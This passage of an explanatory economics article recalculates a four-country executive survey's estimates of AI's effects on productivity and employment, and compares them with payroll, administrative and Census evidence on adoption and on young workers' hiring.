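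Calculating the change in sales per employee for a whole economy requires weighting firms by their sales. The survey's average understates that change if AI helped mainly firms with high sales per employee, and overstates it if AI helped mainly firms with low sales per employee. It isn't clear which happened. More productive UK firms are more likely to use AI, which suggests the average is too low. But wholesalers and retailers, many of which have high sales per employee, report some of the smallest gains.

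### Combining the four countries

Each country counts toward the total in proportion to the number of answers it supplied. The table recalculates the total from the approximate number of answers in each panel.

| Country | Answers | Reported no effect | Average gain | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 1,000 | 91% | 0.24% | 0.040 |
| UK | 1,900 | 89% | 0.29% | 0.092 |
| Germany | 2,500 | 91% | 0.24% | 0.100 |
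| Australia | 602 | 79% | 0.49% | 0.049 |
| All four | 6,002 | 89% | 0.28% | 0.281 |

Each contribution is the country's share of the answers times its average gain. For Germany, that is 2,500 ÷ 6,002 × 0.24.

The result, 0.28%, is just below the published 0.29%. Rounding could account for the difference. Each country's figure could be up to 0.005 points higher than its rounded value, which would take the total to 0.286%, and that rounds to 0.29%. The exact number of answers makes little difference, since the slightly larger samples in June 2026 slides by Yotzov and colleagues (1,100 US, 2,000 UK, 2,700 German and 600 Australian firms) also produce 0.28%.

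The gap may be due to rounding, or the German average may leave out firms that don't use AI, because the Bundesbank asked only AI users about past effects. In that case, Germany would supply about 1,600 answers instead of 2,500, and the overall figure would be 0.288%, which rounds to the published 0.29%. The country figures are rounded too coarsely to show which explanation is right.

With either set of sample sizes, the US gets only about a sixth of the weight in the total, although its economy is far larger than those of the other three countries combined. Germany gets about 42% because the Bundesbank collected the most answers. If it had collected 5,000, the total would have fallen to 0.27%, even with the same effect from AI at every firm.

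Other ways of combining the countries give similar results:

- Counting each country equally gives 0.32%, because Australia's weight rises from a tenth to a quarter.
- Leaving Australia out gives 0.26%.
- Giving the US 60% of the weight, roughly its share of the four countries' workers, and dividing the rest by number of answers also gives 0.26%.

The choice matters little here because three of the four averages are between 0.24% and 0.29%. It matters more for the job forecasts, which differ between countries.

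### Differences between countries and industries

Australia's average gain is about twice that of the US or Germany because a larger share of its executives reported an effect, more than twice the share in the US. The effects they reported were, if anything, slightly smaller. Dividing each country's average gain by the share of executives who reported any effect gives an average gain among those firms of about 2.7% in the US and Germany (0.24 ÷ 0.09), 2.6% in the UK and 2.3% in Australia.

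Some Australian firms must have reported losses, because the Australian average is below 2.5% and each firm that reports a gain counts as at least 2.5%. Those losses must have lowered the average by more than any larger gains raised it.

For the UK, Yotzov and colleagues also break the results down by industry.

| UK industry | Average gain over three years |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 0.8% |
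| Professional and scientific | 0.5% |
| Manufacturing | 0.5% |
| Accommodation and food | 0.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 0.3% |
| Administration and support | 0.2% |
| Recreational services | 0.2% |
| Other services | 0.2% |
| Health | 0.2% |
| Transport and storage | 0.2% |
| Real estate | 0.1% |
| Wholesale and retail | 0.1% |
| Construction | 0.0% |
| Other production | 0.0% |

"Other production" covers farming, mining, energy and water. Yotzov and colleagues describe the effects as positive in every industry, so the two zeros at the bottom must be gains of less than 0.05%.

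Software companies, broadcasters, law firms and consultancies are at the top of the table, as one would expect, because they sell work done largely on computers and a language model can help with much of it. It can help less with bricklaying and farming. Even the leading industry's gain is below 1% over three years, so the low national average isn't just the result of mixing a few transformed industries with many untouched ones.

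The gap between 0.4% and 0.3% in the middle of the table is less convincing than the gap between 0.8% and 0.0%. Hotels and restaurants have the lowest adoption rate of any UK industry, at 58%, but report a larger gain than finance and insurance, where 86% of firms use AI. This may have a real cause, such as booking and ordering systems that let a restaurant serve more customers with the same staff, or it may be chance. The survey has around 1,900 answers across 14 industries, an average of about 135 each. If all firms counted equally, three executives switching from "no impact" to "large positive" would raise an industry's average by 0.17 points. With employment weights, a single big employer could do the same.

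### How big is a gain of 0.29%?

For an employee who works 1,700 hours a year, a 0.29% gain adds about as much output as five more hours of work at the old pace.

The survey's gain of about 0.1% a year isn't negligible given how slowly UK productivity has been growing. The Bank of England put the economy's potential productivity growth at 0.5% in 2024–25, according to *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*, an interview by the financial news service MNI. The survey's gain is about a fifth of that. The comparison is only a guide to scale, since the Bank's estimate is for the whole economy and the survey's figure is for sales per employee at existing firms.

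AI's contribution to productivity may have sped up over the three years, which a yearly average would not show. Many firms had started using AI only in the past year, so much of the gain could have come late. If all of it came in 2025, AI added nothing in the first two years and 0.29% in the third. The survey has only one figure for the whole period, so it can't show how the gain was spread across the years.

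Among the 11% of executives who reported any effect, the average was a gain of about 2.6% (0.29 ÷ 0.11), compared with 0.29% across all firms.

An average of 2.6% is just above the value assigned to a small gain, and two different sets of answers could produce it. Nearly all of the 11% may have reported small gains, with no firms reporting losses and only about 0.3% of firms reporting large gains. Alternatively, a fair number of firms may have reported large gains while others reported losses that lowered the average. The invented split for the UK is a mild version of this second case. Yotzov and colleagues describe the answers as leaning towards gains in all four countries, which implies that some firms in each reported losses.

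If the entire 0.29% gain came from the 69% of firms that use AI, their average gain was 0.42%, or about 0.14% a year. This is still small, so including firms that don't use AI explains only a little of the low result.

### What if the assigned values are wrong?

The assigned values are assumptions, and nobody knows how large the effects inside each category were. A firm that gained 0.8% and one that gained 4.8% both count as 2.5%. The table below shows how the total changes with other values. It uses the split from the UK example, which fits the four-country total equally well, and assumes losses are the same size as gains.

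| Value of a small effect | Value of a large effect | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.20% |
| 2.5% | 6% | 0.26% |
| 2.5% | 7.5% | 0.29% |
| 4% | 7.5% | 0.38% |
| 2.5% | 15% | 0.43% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.58% |

The last row doesn't depend on the invented split, because doubling both values doubles the average however the answers divide between the categories. A small effect can be at most 5%, so the total stays below about 0.6% unless large effects averaged more than 15% or losses were typically much smaller than gains.

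The other rows do depend on the split. If no firm had reported a loss, almost all the gains would have been small. Raising the large value to 15% would then lift the average only to 0.31%, and cutting the small value to 1% would lower it to 0.13%.

A large effect could certainly mean 15% at a ten-person design studio that has reorganised its work around AI. That is harder to imagine at a supermarket chain, where most employees stack shelves, drive vans or serve customers. Because firms are weighted by employment, a few very large gains at small firms would raise the true average only slightly. For a large effect at a typical employee's firm, 7.5% seems a reasonable guess, though the five answers can't confirm it.

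Gains and losses needn't be the same size either. In the UK example, if large gains averaged 15% but large losses only 7.5%, the total would be 0.46%. One might expect this imbalance from a useful technology, because a firm can drop an AI tool that hurts its sales and expand its use of one that helps.

### How much depends on the zero

The value for "no impact" matters more than the other values because it applies to 89% of the answers. If the firms that gave this answer had some average gain that their executives didn't notice, the total becomes:

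total gain = 0.29 + 0.89 × average gain hidden in the "no impact" answers

A hidden average of 0.1% would raise the total to 0.38%, as much as raising the small value from 2.5% to 4% does in the UK example. A hidden average of 0.5% would raise the total to about 0.7%, or roughly a quarter of a percent a year.

An average unreported gain of 0.5% is not an extreme assumption. The middle answer in the Bundesbank's separate question about generative AI covers changes of up to 1%. If executives ignored changes that small, and gains at the firms below that line were spread evenly between zero and 1%, the unreported gains would average 0.5%.

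But it can't apply equally to everyone who chose the middle answer, because about 31% of firms use no AI and most of those should have had no hidden gain. If all of them answered "no impact", then 58% of all firms use AI and gave the same answer. A hidden gain of 0.5% at those firms alone would raise the overall gain to 0.58%, double the published figure.

The estimate could also be too high. Some firms may have lost a little productivity while staff learned new tools or checked unreliable output, and their executives may not have noticed. An average hidden loss of about 0.33% would cancel the reported gain.

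The "no impact" category in the middle affects the total much more than the outer categories do. For the total to reach 1% with the UK split and small effects at 2.5%, large effects would have to average about 47%, which is hard to believe. A hidden gain of 0.8% at the "no impact" firms would also bring the total to 1%. Over three years that is less than 0.3% a year, which few finance chiefs could detect among ordinary fluctuations in sales.

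None of this is evidence that the hidden gain exists. Counting "no impact" answers as zero is the simplest choice, and it avoids adding a gain that no executive reported. But 0.29% is then best read as the gain executives noticed. The survey can rule out large gains at most firms, if executives would have recognised them, but it can't distinguish a true average of 0.3% from one of 0.7%.

### What the confidence intervals cover

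Yotzov and colleagues show 90% confidence intervals around the averages in their charts. These intervals reflect the uncertainty that comes from surveying a sample of firms instead of all of them. If the researchers repeatedly drew new samples and calculated an interval from each, about 90% of those intervals would contain the average they would get by surveying every firm.

The approximate width is easy to work out for a simple survey in which every answer counts equally:

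margin either side = 1.645 × standard deviation of the assigned values ÷ √number of answers

With the split in the UK example, the standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points. The margin of error is then about 0.05 points for the UK's 1,900 answers and 0.03 points for all 6,000, so the four-country total would be between 0.26% and 0.32%. These figures are illustrative, and the published intervals may be wider. Employment weights increase the uncertainty because a few large employers account for much of the weighted average, so the estimate is only as precise as one from a smaller sample. Yotzov and colleagues don't describe how they computed their intervals or whether they allowed for this.

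A narrow interval makes it unlikely that the positive average is due only to chance in which firms were sampled, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the second decimal place. If firm size is ignored, 24 of 6,000 executives switching from "no impact" to "small positive" would move the total by 0.01 points.

The calculation also counts every firm with a large gain as exactly 7.5% and every "no impact" firm as exactly zero, so uncertainty about those values doesn't widen the interval. The interval also doesn't account for executives who misjudge AI's effect, or for differences between firms that answered the survey and firms that didn't. A larger sample wouldn't reduce these errors. With 60,000 answers instead of 6,000, the margin of error would fall from 0.03 points to about 0.01, but if the "no impact" firms had actually gained 0.5%, the estimate would still be 0.45 points too low.

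## Why does the average effect on employment come out at zero?

The average is zero mainly because few executives reported any change in employment, and among those who did, some reported gains and others losses. US and UK executives leaned slightly towards losses, while German and Australian executives leaned slightly towards gains.

### Gains and losses by country

| Country | Reported no effect | Average effect over three years | Contribution to total |
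|---|---|---|---|
| US | 89% | −0.09% | −0.015 |
| UK | 89% | −0.14% | −0.044 |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | +0.029 |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | +0.032 |
| All four | just over 90% | 0.00% | +0.002 |

Yotzov and colleagues calculated these averages the same way as the productivity figures. The last column shows each country's average multiplied by that country's approximate share of the answers.

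The average is exactly zero because of how many answers came from each country. Australia supplied only a tenth of the answers, but its positive average offsets almost three-quarters of the UK's losses. The overall average would be −0.03% without Australia, +0.04% if the four countries counted equally, and −0.05% if the US had 60% of the weight. The four countries have about 250 million jobs, judging by how Yotzov and colleagues convert percentages into jobs elsewhere in the paper, so each of these alternatives would mean roughly 100,000 jobs gained or lost over three years.

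Sampling error also matters more when the averages are this close to zero. If a quarter of the effects US executives reported were large, the margin of error on the US figure would be at least 0.07 percentage points, so −0.09% would be barely distinguishable from no effect.

Executives noticed little job creation or job destruction from AI, even before the two offset each other, so the zero average is unlikely to hide large losses at some firms and equally large gains at others. Suppose every reported effect was small, and so counted as 2.5%. To produce the UK average of −0.14%, the share of firms with losses must then exceed the share with gains by 5.6 percentage points (0.14 ÷ 2.5). Since 11% of UK firms reported some effect, about 8.3% had losses and 2.7% had gains. The same calculation for all four countries gives losses at 4.6% of firms and gains at 4.7%, which means that AI removed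 about 0.12% of jobs and added about the same number. If every effect was large instead, the figures would be about 0.35% each way.

Adding each country's employment and productivity effects gives the implied effect on sales. In the UK, sales per employee rose by 0.29% while employment fell by 0.14%, so AI raised the volume of sales by only about 0.15%. Roughly half of the UK's productivity gain came from having fewer employees. The US figures also imply a 0.15% rise in sales. In Australia, employment and sales per employee both rose, which implies about 0.8% more sales. Australian executives appear to have seen AI as a way to grow, though their panel is the newest and its results are unweighted.

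### Which industries lost jobs?

Within the UK, the average effect ranged from −0.4% in accommodation and food and in transport and storage to +0.1% in construction. One wouldn't expect chatbots to affect hotels, restaurants and hauliers most, but the survey also asked about robots, driverless vehicles and other kinds of AI.

Hotels and restaurants reported a 0.4% productivity gain and a 0.4% job loss, so they appear to have served the same number of customers with slightly fewer staff. The transport figures are harder to explain, because a 0.2% productivity gain and a 0.4% job loss imply that AI reduced the industry's sales.

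There may be no particular reason for the −0.4%. Each industry has about 135 answers on average, so seven firms reporting large losses would be enough to produce that figure if all firms counted equally and none reported a gain.

### What a headcount question can't show

Executives reported AI's effect on "the number of employees in your business", which can stay the same even when a firm changes its workforce a great deal.

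Suppose an accountancy firm with 50 staff normally hires five graduates a year to replace five leavers. This year it uses AI to check invoices and draft tax returns, so it hires two graduates and three experienced accountants instead. The firm still has 50 staff, so its finance chief would be right to answer "no impact" when asked about employment, even though three graduates have missed out on a first job and the wage bill has gone up.

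The number of employees also doesn't measure their hours, pay or tasks. The accountancy firm could cut overtime, hold back a pay rise or move half its staff from preparing accounts to advising clients and still give the same answer.

Freelancers and staff at outside suppliers are not the firm's employees either, so a publisher that stops commissioning translators cuts work without cutting its own headcount. The research by Teutloff and others on freelance writing and translation also found a 24% rise in demand for freelance machine-learning programming, and that work would be missing from headcount figures too.

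Finally, the survey misses firms that have closed. If AI drove a small copywriting agency out of business in 2024, the survey doesn't count the jobs lost there. It also misses jobs at the newest firms. Yotzov and colleagues note that Americans have been starting businesses much faster since 2021 than before the pandemic, so there may be many of these jobs. Leaving out closures makes the survey's average too high, while leaving out start-ups makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

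### What payroll records show about young workers

Researchers can answer one of these questions with payroll records, which list each employee's age and job. The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by Stanford economists. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. The study follows a fixed set of firms, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026.

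The economists ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and divided them into five groups from least to most exposed. They compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

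The gap has changed between versions of the paper, partly because the method has. The original August 2025 version reported a relative decline of 13%, and the November 2025 version reported 16%. Both estimates adjusted for shocks to individual firms, such as a collapse in an employer's sales, but the 19% figure does not. Without the adjustment, the gap was 15% in the July 2025 data, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months, rather than the six between the published 13% and 19%.

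Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI, which is consistent with the executives' answers. Total employment in the researchers' sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by about 4%.

The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left fell in both groups, and at least as much in the most exposed. Base pay barely diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

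### Evidence from France, Denmark and Canada

French data show particularly clearly how hiring can fall while headcount hardly changes. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared hiring in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It used administrative records of people starting and ending permanent jobs between January 2019 and March 2026, along with a central bank survey of firms' AI use.

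Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main numbers for people aged 21 to 29, measured from November 2022 to March 2026:

| Change in permanent jobs | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

The fall in exposed occupations comes to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year. But young people in those occupations also became less likely to leave. An employer that used to hire 20 young people a year and lose 20 would, after the changes in the table, hire about 14.4 and lose 15.4. Its headcount would fall by only one a year, even though it made nearly six fewer hires. This fits the other main finding by Bergeaud and colleagues, that total employment did not differ significantly between firms using AI intensively and other firms.

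The example also shows why a fall in hiring is weak evidence that AI is replacing people. When fewer employees leave, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so some of the fall may come from young workers staying in their jobs.

Yotzov and colleagues cite Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which estimated that chatbots had near-zero effects on earnings and employment in Denmark. The paper covered individual workers as well as workplaces, so it addresses some of what a headcount question misses, including pay. However, its results run only to 2024, and much of the gap for young workers in the US has opened since then.

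In November 2026, Statistics Canada also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

### Can young people lose out while the average stays at zero?

We can use the Stanford figures to work out how much the young-worker gap would affect a firm's total headcount. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. The table applies these shares to a firm that had 1,000 employees that month, using 10% as the upper limit for young workers' share.

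| Employees aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| In exposed jobs | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| In other jobs | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 | 110 |

The firm has 12 fewer young employees than it would have had without the gap, or 1.2% of its original workforce. The same calculation for July 2025, a few months before the US executives answered, gives roughly 0.9%.

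That is a small share of all jobs, but about ten times the 0.09% loss that US executives reported. Young workers are too few for their losses to cause a large fall in total employment, but the losses are large enough to show up in the survey. If AI caused the whole gap, something other than the small number of young workers must explain why the executives' average is so close to zero.

Firms may have hired older people instead of young ones. The example firm could make up for its 12 missing young workers by adding only 1.3% to its other 900 staff. *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their first job* (Örebro University, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Sweden, where young people are finding it harder to get AI-related jobs while employment among older workers is rising.

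The US data neither confirm this nor rule it out. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs grew by about 10%, much like employment in less exposed jobs. If older workers had replaced the young, their numbers should have grown a little faster in exposed jobs than elsewhere. But if half of the firm's 900 older staff work in exposed jobs, replacing 12 young people would increase the number of older staff in those jobs by only 2.7%. The estimates for workers over 35 have standard errors of about three percentage points, so an increase of that size could easily go undetected.

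The executives may also have overlooked the effect. If the example firm grew at the average rate for the ADP sample, it has about 1,060 employees today. Its finance chief sees 60 more people on the payroll and might not think of the 12 graduates the firm never hired, or connect them with AI. The accurate answer would be "small negative", but the finance chief could understandably choose "no impact", which counts as zero. If most firms made this mistake, the survey's average could be close to zero even though AI had reduced employment by about 1%.

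Executives can also overstate the job losses caused by AI. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, notes that firms sometimes use AI as an excuse for redundancies that have other causes. An executive who has given staff that explanation may repeat it in a survey.

### How much of the young-worker gap is due to AI?

The remaining possibility is that AI caused only part of the gap, or none of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have estimated AI's causal effect.

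Rising interest rates were one of the first alternatives to AI as an explanation for the decline in young people's employment. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed them for the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates. Young people's employment growth differed by 17.8 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI with this adjustment, and by 17.9 without it. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. This is fairly strong evidence against interest rates as the main cause, but the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the rise affected office work.

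Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation for the fall in early-career hiring. Many of the jobs that a language model can help with can also be done from home, and employers may be less willing to take on beginners they can't train in person. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They argue that it is premature to blame AI for the fall, because exposure to AI is so closely correlated with working from home. Controlling for remote work considerably weakened the link between AI and hiring in their data, but in the ADP data the same measure of remote work reduced the difference only from 17.9 to 15.2 points.

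Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the two studies disagree mainly because they use different data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles, which people write themselves, while the ADP payroll records come from employers. But the ADP sample is biased towards larger firms and AI-exposed occupations, so neither study is conclusive.

Adjusting for education changes the result the most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fell from about 18 points to 9 and was only marginally significant. In a second sample of firms, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer significant. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having their studies disrupted by the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment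 removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Some of the decline also looks like a return to normal after the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 came after ChatGPT's release and left relative employment in exposed jobs well below where it started, which a return to normal can't explain.

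The best evidence that AI played a part comes from how people use it. Using records of conversations with the chatbot Claude, the economists separated occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, while working alongside AI was not clearly linked to a decline. The effect was weaker among older workers. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern.

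Even if AI did cause the gap, it may be smaller in the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, it was only 2.2 points and not statistically significant. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the discrepancy, since the unweighted figure is 4.7 points.

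For the firm with 1,000 employees, halving the gap, as the education adjustment does, would reduce the loss from 1.2% of the workforce to 0.6%. If the gap was as small nationally as the household survey suggests, the loss would be between 0.2% and 0.4%. The lower end of that range is close to the 0.09% that US executives reported, and a little extra hiring of older workers, or a few executives who missed the change, would be enough to explain the difference.

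## Why do so many firms use AI and report no effect?

Most firms that used AI used it very little. The typical executive used it for an hour a week or less, and US employees averaged under two hours. A published estimate of how much AI speeds up work implies that this much use could raise a firm's productivity by about 2%. Executives reported a far smaller gain, so light use can't be the whole explanation.

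### What counts as using AI

Executives could select more than one technology from a list, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a firm towards the 69% adoption rate if it used any of them. A surveyor's office where one person drafts emails with ChatGPT therefore counts as much as a haulier of the same size that plans every delivery with machine learning.

| Technology | Firms using it, all four countries |
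|---|---|
| Text generation with large language models | 41% |
| Data processing with machine learning | about 30% |
| Visual content creation | about 30% |
| Image processing with machine learning | 20% |
| Robotics | 9% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3% |

The list also included "other", which 35% of UK firms ticked in the winter of 2025–26, up from 23% early in 2025. That was slightly more than the 33% that ticked text generation, and it isn't clear what these firms meant by "other".

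The adoption rate was 78% in the US, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. All but the Australian figure are employment-weighted, so they count everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, including employees who never use it.

### Why the US Census Bureau reports a much lower rate

The Census Bureau asks US businesses about AI every two weeks, and in December 2025 about 18% said they used it. The figure had reached 25.0% by 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Bureau's data. By then the question used the term "Super Intelligence or SI", a change that Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, traces to a presidential executive order. The last figure under the old name was 24.6%, so the change of name seems to have made little difference to the responses.

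Weighting accounts for some of the gap between 18% and 78%. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and most American firms are tiny, while large firms employ most people and use AI more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, considers differences in sampling and weighting the most important reason for the gap. But when Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census answers by employment, they got 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points.

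UK surveys of AI adoption show a similar gap. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites an official survey that put adoption at 24.3% among firms with fewer than ten employees and 44.4% among those with at least 250. No weighting of those firms could produce the Decision Maker Panel's 71%, because adoption was well below that even in the largest size group.

The wording of the questions probably matters more. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to "any of its business functions", the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau still asks a single yes-or-no question about the past two weeks. By contrast, a list that names visual content creation may remind an executive that a marketing assistant uses an image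 generator.

Respondents also have to decide whether employees' own use of AI counts as use by the firm. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI at 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment, and some of those firms did not report that the business itself used AI.

Bloom, who co-authored the survey, thinks the Census figure is too low because junior employees fill in the form and don't know the whole firm, according to *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, Balsinde's summary of a talk Bloom gave in February 2026. Allen doubts that this is the main reason, since only 10–11% of Census respondents say they don't know. He adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI, which would push the executives' figure up. He treats the 78% as a good upper bound on the share of people who have access to AI at work.

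### How many AI users saw no effect?

About 31% of firms used no AI, so they would not be expected to report an effect from it. Excluding them changes the result only slightly. If every firm that reported a productivity effect used AI, those firms make up 16% of AI users (11 ÷ 69), and the other 84% reported no effect.

| Country | Use AI | Reported a productivity effect | AI users that saw none |
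|---|---|---|---|
| US | 78% | 9% | at least 88% |
| UK | 71% | 11% | at least 85% |
| Germany | 65% | 9% | at least 86% |
| Australia | 59% | 21% | at least 64% |
| All four | 69% | 11% | at least 84% |

These are minimums because a few non-users may have reported effects too. If the German results leave out non-users, the figure for all four countries rises to about 86%.

The US has the highest adoption rate of the four countries and Australia the lowest, yet Australian executives were more than twice as likely as American executives to report an effect. Four countries with differently built panels are not enough to establish a pattern, but there is no sign here that effects are more common where more firms use AI.

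A stricter definition of adoption would lower the share of AI users that reported no effect. If only 32% of the US workforce is at firms that use AI by the Census Bureau's definition, the 9% that reported an effect could be as many as 28% of users. Even then, 72% of users would have reported no effect.

Firms surveyed by the Census Bureau gave similar answers about jobs. Tabarrok reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. These firms were probably all AI users, because 5.4% had reported a change two years earlier, when only about 5% of all firms used AI. So high a share would be nearly impossible if the respondents had included firms that didn't use AI.

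### How much did people use AI?

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how often they personally used AI in a typical working week. As with the productivity question, they turned each answer into a number and took the average.

| Answer | Share of executives | Assigned hours | Share × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% | 0.5 | 0.205 |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% | 3 | 0.720 |
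| More than 5 hours | 7% | 7.5 | 0.525 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.45 |

The published average for executives' AI use is 1.5 hours a week, with the US highest at 1.7. The 31% of executives who used AI for more than an hour a week account for 86% of the total time. The average also depends on the value assigned to the heaviest users. If that group averaged 15 hours, the overall average would be about two hours.

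A finance chief's own AI use is an imperfect guide to use across the firm, so the employee survey is a useful check. US employees reported using generative AI for their jobs for an average of 1.8 hours in the previous week, counting non-users as zero. A similar survey of about 2,000 UK employees found an average of about two hours.

Other US evidence also points to light use. Allen reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a St. Louis Fed working paper, finds that generative AI had reached a wide range of jobs, but fewer than half of the workers in most occupations used it. Use within firms is also narrow, with 57% of the AI-using firms in the Census data using it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT.

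### How large a gain could such light use produce?

A simple formula gives a rough ceiling:

largest gain = weekly hours of AI use × extra output per hour of use ÷ weekly hours worked

Rogelberg cites a 2023 estimate by MIT researchers that AI could improve a worker's performance by nearly 40%. If an employee got 40% more done during the 1.8 hours a week spent with AI, the extra output would equal about 43 minutes of ordinary work, or 1.8% of a 40-hour week.

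| Hours with AI | Extra output per hour | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 1.8 | 40% | 1.8% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 5.0% |

At the current level of use, even a tool that doubled workers' speed while they used it would add less than 5% to their output, so there was no reason to expect these firms to report gains of 10% or 20% from employees' use of chatbots.

But US executives reported an average gain of 0.24%, less than a seventh of the 1.8% ceiling. Even if the true average were twice as high because some of them overlooked small gains when they ticked "no impact", firms would still be missing most of the possible gain.

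The ceiling is approximate. It may be too high because employees used AI less earlier in the three years (UK executives' use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week during 2025) and because a 40% improvement is unlikely on every task. But it may be too low because it leaves out robots and other systems that run without a user, as well as any gain from reorganising the firm around AI.

### Saved time that doesn't become sales

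Firms may report no effect partly because they never turned the time their employees saved into sales, as in the earlier example of the insurance broker. Rogelberg describes a Stanford study of 200,000 US households in which generative AI made online chores such as planning a trip 76% to 176% more efficient. People spent the time they saved with friends or watching television. Employees have less freedom than people at home, but someone who finishes a report an hour early doesn't necessarily start another one.

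The consultancy McKinsey's annual survey found that organisations were still trying to capture more of the benefits workers get from using AI individually (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). McKinsey sells advice on this problem, so it has an interest in reporting that it exists. Nearly a third of respondents also said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI. A smaller software bill raises profits but leaves sales per employee unchanged, so this is another real benefit that would not appear in sales figures.

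US employees reported only slightly larger gains than executives, which is weak evidence against the idea that employees are saving a lot of time that finance chiefs can't see. Employees put AI's effect on their employer's sales per worker at 0.49% over three years, about twice the US executives' figure but still far below 1.8%. The evidence is weak because the question was about sales, and many employees don't know their employer's sales.

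### Slow reorganisation and the J-curve

US productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995, eight years after Solow's remark about computers. By that standard, three years of small effects from AI are not surprising.

One explanation for such delays is that a firm has to change how it works before a new technology raises productivity. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, shows how these changes can make productivity appear to fall first. Staff spend time on training, cleaning up data and redesigning procedures. These are investments, but they mostly don't count as output, so the firm seems to produce less with the same number of people. Once the new procedures are in place, they help produce output that does count, and measured productivity rises. On a graph, the fall and later rise look like a J.

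Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to reorganise its work around AI for a year. The other 95 each produce 3% more with the new tools. Total output falls to 97.85% of its former level (95 × 1.03), so sales per employee fall by about 2%. The next year the five return to their usual jobs and everyone produces 8% more than before AI, so sales per employee are 8% above their original level.

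Coyle and colleagues found that AI adoption in UK firms was more closely tied to organisational capital, meaning good management practices and ways of working, than adoption of other technologies was. Firms that were good at setting targets were more likely to adopt AI. However, the J-curve describes what happens to firms after they start using AI, which this result doesn't cover.

The executives' answers show little sign of a dip in productivity. At most about 5% of firms can have reported a loss. If more had, the average could not have reached 0.29%, even if every reported gain was large. Early gains may have hidden the productivity lost to reorganising, or most firms may not have started reorganising. The second explanation seems more likely, because 57% of US adopters use AI in three or fewer functions. If so, the larger gains depend on firms reorganising, which they may not do.

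### Tools of little value to most firms

The simplest explanation is that the AI available up to the winter of 2025–26 wasn't much use to most businesses. A care home or a building firm sells little that a language model can produce.

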